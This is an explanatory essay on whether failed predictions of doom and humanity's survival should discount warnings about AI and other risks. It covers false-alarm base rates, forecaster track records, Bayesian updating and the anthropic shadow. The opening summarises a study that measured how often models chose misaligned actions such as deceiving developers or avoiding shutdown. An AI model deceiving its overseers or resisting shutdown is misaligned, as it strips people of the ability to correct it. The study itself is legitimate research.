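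Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and one from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations similar to some of the scenarios but not others.

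| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on others. After all four models received the same further training to make them safe and helpful, the one trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more accounts of bad behaviour may be easier to correct, though they also found that some ways of adding such documents did lasting harm.

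Removing existing discussion of AI had a larger effect, which suggests that what people write about AI affects the models. But the filter removed neutral and hopeful text as well as pessimistic text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pessimistic forecasts. The models also only chose between two written answers, and a model that picks the honest one may act differently when it has a real task and tools.

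The documents about good behaviour had the largest effect, and most of it survived later training. Developers worried about gloomy text can therefore add examples of good behaviour, and nobody has to stop publishing warnings for fear that AI models will be trained on them.

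## What failed predictions of doom say about the next one

Several predicted disasters never happened, including the famine Paul Ehrlich forecast, the swine flu epidemic expected in 1976 and the general collapse that some people expected on 1 January 2000. Many people conclude from such cases that the next prediction of doom is probably wrong too. They now use this argument mostly against warnings about AI.

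### The argument from the track record

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the fear of our own technology rising up and destroying us is deeply coded into our culture. He traced it to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a public debate that year. He said people had voiced such fears about every technological or cultural change, and gave as examples Socrates's objection that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's fear that it would lose control of doctrine because of printing, and the belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 km/h.

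Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Thoughtful people took both men seriously. Governments that believed in overpopulation sterilised people by force, and the article predicts that fear of AI will also lead to deaths, by delaying drugs that AI could help discover. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to not end before people realise that the reasoning was wrong.

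Unlike Ehrlich, Yudkowsky evidently thinks disaster might be prevented, since he wants governments to take measures as drastic as tracking computer chips and bombing rogue data centres. His forecast is also conditional, in that he says everyone will most likely die if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI. Ehrlich wrote that no crash programme could prevent the famines. The article calls both men fatalists who think there is nothing to do but wait for death, even though it also criticises Yudkowsky for the measures he wants.

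An alarm is weak evidence of danger if people raise alarms about harmless things almost as readily as about harmful ones. A careful sceptic can therefore give alarms little weight while accepting that some things do go wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. That makes 90 true alarms and 540 false ones, so an alarm should raise the probability of danger only from 10% to 90/630, or about 14%.

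A long record of false alarms is a good reason to ignore the next alarm and examine the technology itself, but it doesn't show that the technology is safe. If people raised the alarm about every technology, an alarm would leave a 10% probability of danger unchanged. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if people worried more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, which would be strange.

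### Lists of failures

A list of failed predictions can't show whether people raise the alarm indiscriminately, because it doesn't show how often warnings are false. Newspapers have printed many thousands of warnings, so someone who wants 50 false ones can find them whether most warnings are false or most are true.

LeCun's examples also suffer from survivorship bias. Writing, printing and trains are still in use partly because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. When critics of a technology are right, people often abandon it. Petrol no longer contains lead, and hydrogen airships no longer carry passengers across the Atlantic. Suppose people raised the alarm about 100 technologies. Sixty were safe and are still in use, while 40 were harmful and only five of those are still in use. Someone who looked only at the technologies still in use would find that 60 of 65 alarms, or 92%, had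 been false, although the true figure was 60%.

Pessimists also choose examples that suit their view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries about AI, likes to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be confidently wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens. Scientists were right, for example, that perpetual-motion machines were impossible.

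Some warnings on the sceptics' lists were also partly correct. Printing did help Protestant reformers to break the Church's control of doctrine, and people do memorise less when they can write things down. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he worried, correctly, that his opponents met there to talk politics, though coffee often appears on lists of silly panics.

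Critics of this defence rightly reply that listing pessimists who were proved right is no better than listing those who were proved wrong. The defence does show, though, that old warnings are hard to score, because the scorer has to choose between asking whether the predicted event happened and asking whether it was bad. The Church correctly predicted what printing would do, but most people today are glad it happened.

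### Counting alarms more fairly

To find out how often alarms are false, researchers need a set of alarms chosen by someone who didn't know how they would turn out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), where he judged 31 health warnings about technology with several decades of hindsight. He took them from a list of public controversies that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. The warnings dated from 1948 to 1971 and concerned such things as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, contraceptive pills and nuclear tests.

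Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings were valid. That is 58%, although with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%. A warning was more likely to be valid if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government official or a campaign group. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference, so having loud supporters is not a reason to dismiss a warning.

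These are only tendencies. According to the review, Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* fails both tests, because she wrote as a journalist and citizen, and the public had just been through other alarms. Mazur's count also covers only warnings that became controversies, and none of them was about the end of civilisation.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments regulate things that turn out to be harmless. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases described as false alarms. They found 88, most in four works, and checked each against later scientific reviews.

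| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Governments regulated a harmless thing | 4 | Saccharin |

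The four confirmed false alarms involved saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; the swine flu vaccination of 1976; extra maize that American officials had farmers plant in 1971 because they feared a crop disease; and irradiated food, which the US government was long reluctant to allow. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's figure of four false alarms in 88 cases depends heavily on definitions. They leave out the scare about the MMR vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, but it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led many parents to refuse the vaccine. They also call an alarm false only if they have at least 67% confidence that the thing was harmless. Scientists rarely declare anything harmless, so a false alarm can remain "undecided" for decades. Hansen and Tickner mention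 that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. If all the undecided and unregulated cases were false alarms, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%, instead of 5%.

Some of the cases have become clearer since. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Other verdicts are debatable. In 1959 American officials warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Mazur counts this as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided.

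They also say that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. But their evidence on ignored dangers comes from an earlier report by the same agency, and all of that report's case studies were of ignored dangers. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. That suggests false alarms are rare, but nobody has yet counted both kinds of mistake in the same sample.

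The 88 cases are still good evidence about the lists sceptics use. Nearly a third of the warnings that somebody had singled out as false were about real dangers. One was ozone depletion, which a 1994 book dismissed nine years after British scientists reported the Antarctic hole.

Even a complete record showing that most predictions of doom had failed wouldn't be enough to decide how to respond to the next one. Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, but it is still wise to take shelter. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the harm it would prevent, weighted by the chance of that harm, is greater than the burden of taking it.

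### Which record applies

Tornado warnings, health scares and prophecies of the end of the world have proved right at very different rates. The probability we give to a new warning therefore depends on which past cases we compare it with, known as its reference class.

Sceptics often compare warnings about AI with religious prophecies, which have always failed. In September 2025, for example, some Christians expected Jesus to return and take believers up to heaven, but this did not happen. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post, calls this comparison a valid but weak argument. It includes a list by Will Petillo of doomsday predictions that many relevant experts supported.

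| Prediction | Petillo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Population will outgrow food | False, but not really a prediction of doomsday |
| The ozone layer will be destroyed | True, but international cooperation averted it |
| The climate will become disastrous | Probably true if nobody had acted, and probably mostly averted |
| There will be a nuclear war | True, but international cooperation averted it, and it could still happen |

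Petillo is right to separate predictions that rest on evidence anyone can check from predictions that rest on revelation. But he says he wrote the list from memory, and it has only four cases. If three of the four warnings were true, the underlying rate could still be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. His verdicts are also generous. He describes these dangers as threats to human existence, though most scientists who worried about ozone were predicting cancers and damaged crops. Historians also cannot show that cooperation prevented a nuclear war, since deterrence or luck may explain why none happened.

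Expert opinion is still worth considering. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already looked into this and explained why it would not happen. Experts disagree about the danger from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, think it might cause human extinction, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with them, does not.

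The record may also be a poor guide because technology can do more damage than it used to. *Memetic Judo #1* describes an argument by Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, about the "blast radius" of technology. A sword can do more damage than a club, an explosion at a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. He argues that if the worst possible accident keeps getting bigger, it will eventually cover the whole Earth, and the record from when technology was less powerful will not have shown that this could happen.

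A reader replied to the post by comparing AI instead with other new machines, which nearly always break down when people first run them at full power. The reader added that nearly everyone who promised that an invention would change everything was wrong, and that an AI that outwitted humanity on its first attempt, without a fatal software fault, would be a remarkable exception.

Both comparisons are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions. To choose between them, we need to know how AI systems work and how they fail, so we can't use the track record of past predictions to avoid judging the technology directly.

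### Scoring the forecasters

Researchers can score the people who make predictions instead of scoring warnings. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned one such study and described it in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He wanted people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for getting it right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research went through 475 of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and scored the predictions it found, nearly all of which were about events at least 30 years away.

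In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score, and the rest did badly. He then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, to see what they did differently, and he admits that this introduces bias.

| Forecaster | Scored by | Share correct |
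|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | Arb Research | About half |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb Research | About half |
| Robert Heinlein | Arb Research | About 35% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge (chosen from memory) | Luu | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan (chosen from memory) | Luu | 100% |

These percentages are hard to compare. Caplan, an economist, got everything right mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions, and several of Heinlein's successes were obvious, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. How predictions are scored matters even more. Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological progress, has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Luu scored a list that a supporter had cited for this claim and got 7%.

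Most of the predictions in these studies were not about disasters. Kurzweil's were largely hopeful. In 2001, for example, he expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. If futurists have a poor record, that is as much a reason to doubt that AI will save the world as to doubt that it will destroy it.

Luu did find that people who applied one big idea to every subject usually did badly, while the better forecasters knew their field in depth and learned from their mistakes. His examples of such big ideas include both coming environmental doom and near-infinite wealth. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression, not based on a systematic survey, that futurists have been quite good at judging what would become technically possible, but too optimistic about how soon, and poor at foreseeing the long-term effects on society. If that is right,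 a forecast that AI will become very powerful would deserve more trust than a forecast of when it will, or of what will happen to people afterwards.

### How far quiet years should change our minds

People can conclude too much even from a warning that plainly did not come true. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

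The doctor never predicted that 100 mg would kill. Alexander applies the same point to the war in Ukraine, where some people worried that sending more powerful weapons would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose one theory says that each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk of this, while another says that there is no risk, and we start by thinking them equally likely. The 2% theory gives a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941, that three new weapons will pass without a nuclear attack. The other theory gives a probability of 1. After three quiet steps, the probability that the 2% theory is right is

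0.941 / (0.941 + 1) = 0.485.

It has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. It would take 109 quiet steps to bring it down to 10%.

The calculation comes out very differently for forecasters who are more confident.

| Risk claimed at each step | Probability that the claim is right after three quiet steps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

Alexander's example of the second kind of forecaster is "Penny Panic", who announces before every American election that a Republican victory will mean dictatorship. If she puts the chance at 98%, people should stop trusting her almost immediately. By this standard, Ehrlich deserved to lose his credibility on famine within about a decade, because he had been so certain.

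The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step, but the drug's risk rises with the dose. Suppose we know that one of ten increasing doses is the smallest that will kill the patient, and that each is equally likely to be that dose. The first dose then carries a risk of 1 in 10. If the patient survives three doses, the fourth carries a risk of 1 in 7, and if the patient survives eight, the ninth carries a risk of 1 in 2. Each dose the patient survives makes the next more likely to kill, so the doctor's warnings become more urgent even though the earlier ones did not come true.

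Alexander thinks AI resembles the drug. Some critics of a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models argued that people had already worried about smaller models, which turned out to be harmless. He replies that it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, even by 2500, so the only question is when it will.

This reply is persuasive if "dangerous" means able to help terrorists or hack important systems, but it doesn't establish that some level of AI would kill everyone. We know that a large enough dose of any drug is lethal, but we have no comparable knowledge about AI and human extinction. A sceptic can accept that the harm will grow and still deny that it will ever become unlimited.

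People also tend to count precautions as failed predictions. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. Some people now cite this as a false alarm about AI, but the company had not predicted a catastrophe.

### When people acted on the warning

In Alexander's examples, nobody acts to remove the danger. Defenders of pessimism say that disasters were avoided because people acted, and that case calls for a different calculation.

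Suppose there are 200 warnings, of which 100 are about real dangers and 100 are groundless. The groundless ones always pass quietly. If nobody acts, 80 of the real dangers strike and 20 pass quietly by luck. If people take effective action, 90 of the real dangers pass quietly. The table also includes a case of weak action, in which 50 do.

| | Real dangers that end quietly | Groundless warnings that end quietly | Share of quiet outcomes in which the danger was real |
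|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody acted** | 20 | 100 | 20/120, or 17% |
| **People took weak action** | 50 | 100 | 50/150, or 33% |
| **People took effective action** | 90 | 100 | 90/190, or 47% |

If nobody acted on a warning, a quiet outcome is good evidence for the sceptic, because it cuts the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 17%. If people took effective action, a quiet outcome is almost no evidence, because the probability falls only to 47%. Someone who puts the Montreal Protocol or the repair of Russian reactor computers on a list of failed predictions is treating a case of effective action as if nobody had acted.

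But 47% is still less than 50%, so the reply "we acted" takes away most of the sceptic's evidence without giving the pessimist any.

The reply also has to be true. The 1976 swine flu warning belongs near the top of the table because most people never got the vaccine. It is often unclear which row a prediction belongs in, as in the dispute over Italy and the Y2K bug.

The excuse that a disaster didn't happen because people acted on the warning also becomes less convincing the more often it is used, because if that many dangers were real, at least one attempt to prevent them would probably have failed. Suppose a forecaster's warnings are equally likely to be all sound or all groundless, and people act on ten of them, with a 90% chance of preventing each real danger. If the warnings are sound, the chance that all ten pass without a disaster is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they are groundless, it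 is 100%. After ten warnings and no disasters, the probability that the forecaster is sound has fallen from 50% to 0.35/1.35, or about 26%.

### Warnings that nothing could refute

If a disaster would count in a forecaster's favour, a quiet outcome must count against them, even if only slightly. This is because the probability we give a claim before the outcome has to equal the average of the probabilities we would give it after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely those outcomes are. In the case of effective action, the claim starts at 50%. A quiet outcome has a probability of 95% and would lower the claim to 47.4%, while a disaster has a probability of 5% and would raise it to 100%. The average is 0.95 × 47.4% + 0.05 × 100%, which is 50%. Some forecasters would claim to be right whatever happened, on the grounds that their warning prevented any disaster that didn't come, but both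 outcomes can't raise the probability of the same claim.

Pessimists Archive accuses Yudkowsky of making claims of this kind, and reasonably asks for the latest date at which he would admit he was wrong. He once said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them will start in 2028. If his view and a rival theory that there was no danger start at even odds, the effect of the children's survival depends on what "fair" meant. If it meant 50%, the probability of his view would fall to 33%. If it meant 90%, it would fall only to 47%. Because he gave no number, his critics can choose the 50% reading and his supporters the 90% one.

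Sceptics can be just as vague. The same article says that history will prove Yudkowsky wrong, but gives no date either. Hinton was more specific in 2023, when he said that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. Nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043, when the 20 years are up.

If no outcome could count against a forecaster's claims, the forecaster's record is no reason to believe them, however many years go by. The claims may still be true, and people can judge the other reasons for them.

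A forecaster can make a prediction of doom easier to test by also predicting something smaller that should happen first. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's theory that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer implied that the chemicals were already breaking up in the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there. Within a few years, other scientists had sent up balloons and found the chlorine. Finding none would have cast serious doubt on the theory long before anyone could have said whether the warning had worked.

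## What our own survival says about the risk of extinction

Anyone who checks an old forecast of human extinction will find that it failed, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, because nobody would be left to check if it had come true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post replying to a sceptic, uses this point to argue that the track record of failed forecasts doesn't discredit the forecasters and that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job." This defence works even if nobody acted on their warnings.

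A forecast that the world would end on a day now past was wrong, and the defence can't change that. But if the defence works, our survival is no evidence of how dangerous that day was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made an extreme version of this claim in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* They wrote that our survival doesn't even seem to rule out that some cosmic disaster sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, since ours may simply have been lucky.

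### The anthropic shadow

Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions partly by counting past ones. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that these counts underestimate the risk, because the worst events would have left nobody to count them. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no observer could find in their own past, and other writers also use the term for the underestimate.

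Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period. It happens with probability *P*, and if it happens, observers survive it with probability *Q*. Observers exist today if there was no catastrophe (probability 1 − *P*) or if there was one and they survived (probability *PQ*). The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, is 0.5 and the probability that observers survive it, *Q*, is 0.1. Of 1,000 planets, 500 have a catastrophe, and observers survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of the probability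 of events that would certainly kill everyone.

### The coin and the tile

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that survivors should raise their estimates. Toby Crisford explained why in the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, with an example involving a coin and a coloured tile.

Suppose someone has a blue tile and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, there is a 90% chance they paint the tile red. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 50% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. The table shows 1,000 flips of each coin.

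| | Tails, blue tile | Heads, blue tile | Heads, red tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% coin** | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| **10% coin** | 900 | 10 | 90 |

If you see tails, the probability that the coin is the 50% one is 500/1,400, or 36%. A blue tile doesn't change this, because the tile always stays blue after tails. If you see heads, the probability is 500/600, or 83%, and if you see heads and a blue tile, it is 50/60, which is also 83%. The coin's bias affects the tile only through the flip, so once you know how the coin landed, the tile's colour doesn't change the probability.

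People with blue tiles see too few heads. With the 50% coin, only 50 of the 550 blue tiles go with heads, the same 9% as before. But a blue tile is also evidence for the 10% coin, because that coin leaves 910 blue tiles and the 50% coin leaves only 550. Someone who corrects for the missing heads but ignores this evidence will get the wrong answer.

Heads now stands for a catastrophe and the blue tile for our existence. The rate of catastrophe affects our survival only by affecting whether one happened. Once we know that none did, our existence adds no further evidence about the rate, so a past without catastrophe is as good evidence of a low rate as it would be if the catastrophe were harmless.

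A second model in Ćirković and colleagues' own paper supports this reply. It has *N* occasions for a disaster, each of which happens with probability α and kills everyone with probability β. The probability that observers survive and count *k* disasters is

(*N* choose *k*) α<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − α)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup> (1 − β)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Only the last factor comes from survival, and it doesn't contain α. If survivors know how many disasters there were, surviving them can change their estimate of how deadly disasters are (β), but not of how often they happen (α). Suppose they thought every value of α and β equally likely beforehand, and then find that there were two disasters in four occasions. Their average estimate of α is then 50%, the same as the observed frequency, while their average estimate of β falls from 50% to 25%.

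### Nobody sees the red tile

One objection is that people can't observe their own extinction the way they can observe a red tile. Some people conclude from this that survival is never evidence of anything.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, survive the first round, and must play again with either the same gun or the other one. Players who always keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who always switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. Survivors of the first round should therefore conclude that they probably hold the safer gun.

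In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas gives a fuller argument. Thomas imagines an Earth with one inhabitant per generation, where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation and may kill everyone. Jack, the latest inhabitant, counts the past eruptions. Jill, who lives on Mars, safe from eruptions, also studies Earth's history. Unlike Jack, she could have found that everyone on Earth had died.

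Jill has no reason to distrust the count, and she and Jack can know all the same facts about Earth, including that Jack exists. The main thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should trust the count too.

Thomas thinks people believe in the anthropic shadow because of misleading comparisons, such as one with a fishing net. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish isn't evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the existence of a late generation is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare.

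He also explains where the factor of 5.5 comes from. Suppose Jack belongs to the eleventh generation, one eruption in ten is survivable, and there has been one eruption. The observed frequency is 1 in 11. Multiplying it by 5.5 to correct it would give 1 in 2.

| What Jack learns | Probability if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 | Probability if it is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption killed everyone | 0.14% | 39% |
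| There was one eruption, given that none killed everyone | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row favours 1 in 2 by about four to one, and Ćirković and colleagues rely on this effect. But the first row favours 1 in 11 by about 280 to one, so together the rows favour 1 in 11 by about 70 to one. Thomas describes ignoring the first row as base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

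### What it means to find yourself alive

All this assumes that our existence counts as evidence in the ordinary way, which is disputed. Suppose a law of nature gives a vast number of inhabited planets the same risk of extinction. Some will survive even if the risk is high, so the fact that somebody has survived is no evidence that the risk is low. Whether "I have survived" is evidence depends on your view of self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when you are.

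Under the self-indication assumption, you favour theories that make your own existence more likely, which are usually theories on which more people exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called a reference class.

In another invented example, history has two periods of equal length. Between the first and the second, every planet has the same risk of extinction, either 50% or 10%. The two figures seem equally likely beforehand. You find yourself in the second period.

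| Assumption | Probability that the risk is 50% |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 36% |
| Self-sampling from everyone in both periods | 41% |
| Self-sampling only from people in the second period | 50% |

The first answer is the same as in the coin example. Only the third, under which survival is no evidence at all, is the full anthropic shadow. Crisford found that he could preserve the shadow only by choosing a group like this, of observers at the same point in history. He objects that nobody can say which aliens are at the "same" point as us. He also cites Bostrom's own rule that such reasoning is respectable only if its conclusions don't depend much on the choice of group.

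The middle answer is harder to classify. When Rose (2024) posted Thomas's paper on a forum, Philip Trammell calculated 36% under both assumptions for a similar case with a single planet. Lukas Finnveden replied that with two planets self-sampling gives about 39%, which he first took for a small anthropic shadow. Trammell answered that the difference comes from the doomsday argument, a separate claim that you are more likely to find yourself early in history if history is short. In the example above, someone in the first period who used self-sampling would already have given the higher risk a probability of 56%. Reaching the second period lowers that probability to 41%, so survival is still evidence of safety.

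In the same discussion, Scott Alexander thought the anthropic shadow might hold under assumptions no stranger than those behind other puzzles of this kind. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for the assumption the shadow needs. Thomas avoids choosing a group by holding that people should expect ordinary events according to their known chances, whatever they would think if they had forgotten who they were. He admits that this view is controversial.

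### Answers since 2024

Will Howard raised the best practical objection to Thomas's paper. He imagined a game in which a player draws balls from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds, the game master offers a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of extinction. Everyone who gets that far has seen only safe draws, so Howard thought they would be too confident that the jar was safe and should keep their original estimate of its risk. He then simulated the game, found that updating on the safe draws in the ordinary way gave the best results, and withdrew the objection.

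In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) supports the comparison with the tile in a different way, arguing that observers need no special rules because the logic of these problems applies to any set of things that might or might not have entered a sample.

In the latest work, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) address the choice of group. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of being that person among everyone in the group. In the example with two periods, their formula gives 41% if the group includes everyone in both. They argue that the choice of group doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the group is large enough for the question. A group containing only survivors seems too small for a question about how many people survive. If they are right,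 we can't use that group, which is the only choice that would preserve the full shadow.

Before Thomas's paper, Turchin (2022) defended the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* and drew a more alarming conclusion from it. If Earth has survived by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. His main example is runaway global warming. He accepts that we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe with safer planets, but replies that every habitable planet may share some minimum level of danger.

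That may be true, but our survival is not evidence for it. Evidence of luck has to come from other sources, such as Toby Tyrrell's (2020) simulations of many Earth-like planets, in which chance played a large part in whether a planet stayed habitable. Turchin's warning about new kinds of disturbance also doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. People can push the climate in ways that nature never has, and a record of natural changes may not cover those, even if we interpret it correctly.

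### Forecasts that survival can't excuse

Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow can use it to defend very few failed forecasts. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where people live. Famines, computer failures and most wars leave plenty of survivors to record them.

Ćirković and colleagues' formula confirms this. If *P* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity survives it, survivors supposedly underestimate the risk by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which is at most 1/*Q*. Suppose 500 million of the 3.5 billion people alive in 1968 had starved. Humanity would certainly have survived, so *Q* is 1 and no correction is needed. Even if we set *Q* to one person's chance of surviving, 6/7, the correction is at most 17%, whereas Paul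 Ehrlich's forecast of famine deaths was at least 40 times too high.

The same goes for C. P. Snow's forecast that nuclear bombs would be going off by 1970, since a single explosion would have left nearly everyone alive. A full nuclear war might have killed most people, so the formula could give a larger correction for a war, but only if the reply to the shadow argument fails.

### What a long safe record shows

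If survival is ordinary evidence, a long record of it can put an upper limit on the risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is μ, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − μ)<sup>200,000</sup>. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, that chance is less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it is about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The record of the genus *Homo*, about two million years, gives a probable limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

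Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether survivorship bias could undermine these limits and concluded that it probably doesn't. Thomas thinks this test corrects for a bias that doesn't exist, but he accepts the original calculation, so the two sides hardly disagree about natural extinction. The limits also fit other evidence, including how long other mammal species last.

The same calculation shows how little we can learn from a short record, such as the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test.

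| Danger | Years without extinction | Yearly risk probably below | Risk over a century at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |
| Natural causes, *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 77 | 1 in 33 | 95% |

The last row shows only that 77 years of survival can't rule out a risk that would almost certainly kill everyone within a century. It doesn't estimate the danger from nuclear war, which may be much smaller. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although arsenals have grown and shrunk enormously. A technology that nobody has built yet has no record, so our ancestors' long survival is no reason to think it safe.

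Particle accelerators are an exception, because similar collisions happen in nature. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether an accelerator could trigger a collapse of empty space that would destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any accelerator could produce. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this is no reassurance, since nobody could have observed the collapse.

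Tegmark and Bostrom avoided that problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If disasters of this kind were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could strike. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded, with 95% confidence, that such disasters happen at average intervals of at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas repeated the calculation, treating our survival as ordinary evidence, and got 4.5 billion. The result is reassuring even if he is wrong about the shadow.

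### Near misses

People survive near misses and can count them, so near misses can reveal a danger that would be hard to detect from survival alone. Suppose that serious false alarms of nuclear attack happen every five years on average under one theory and every 50 years under another, and that each alarm has a 2% chance of starting a war under both. The yearly risk of war is then 0.4% under the first theory and 0.04% under the second.

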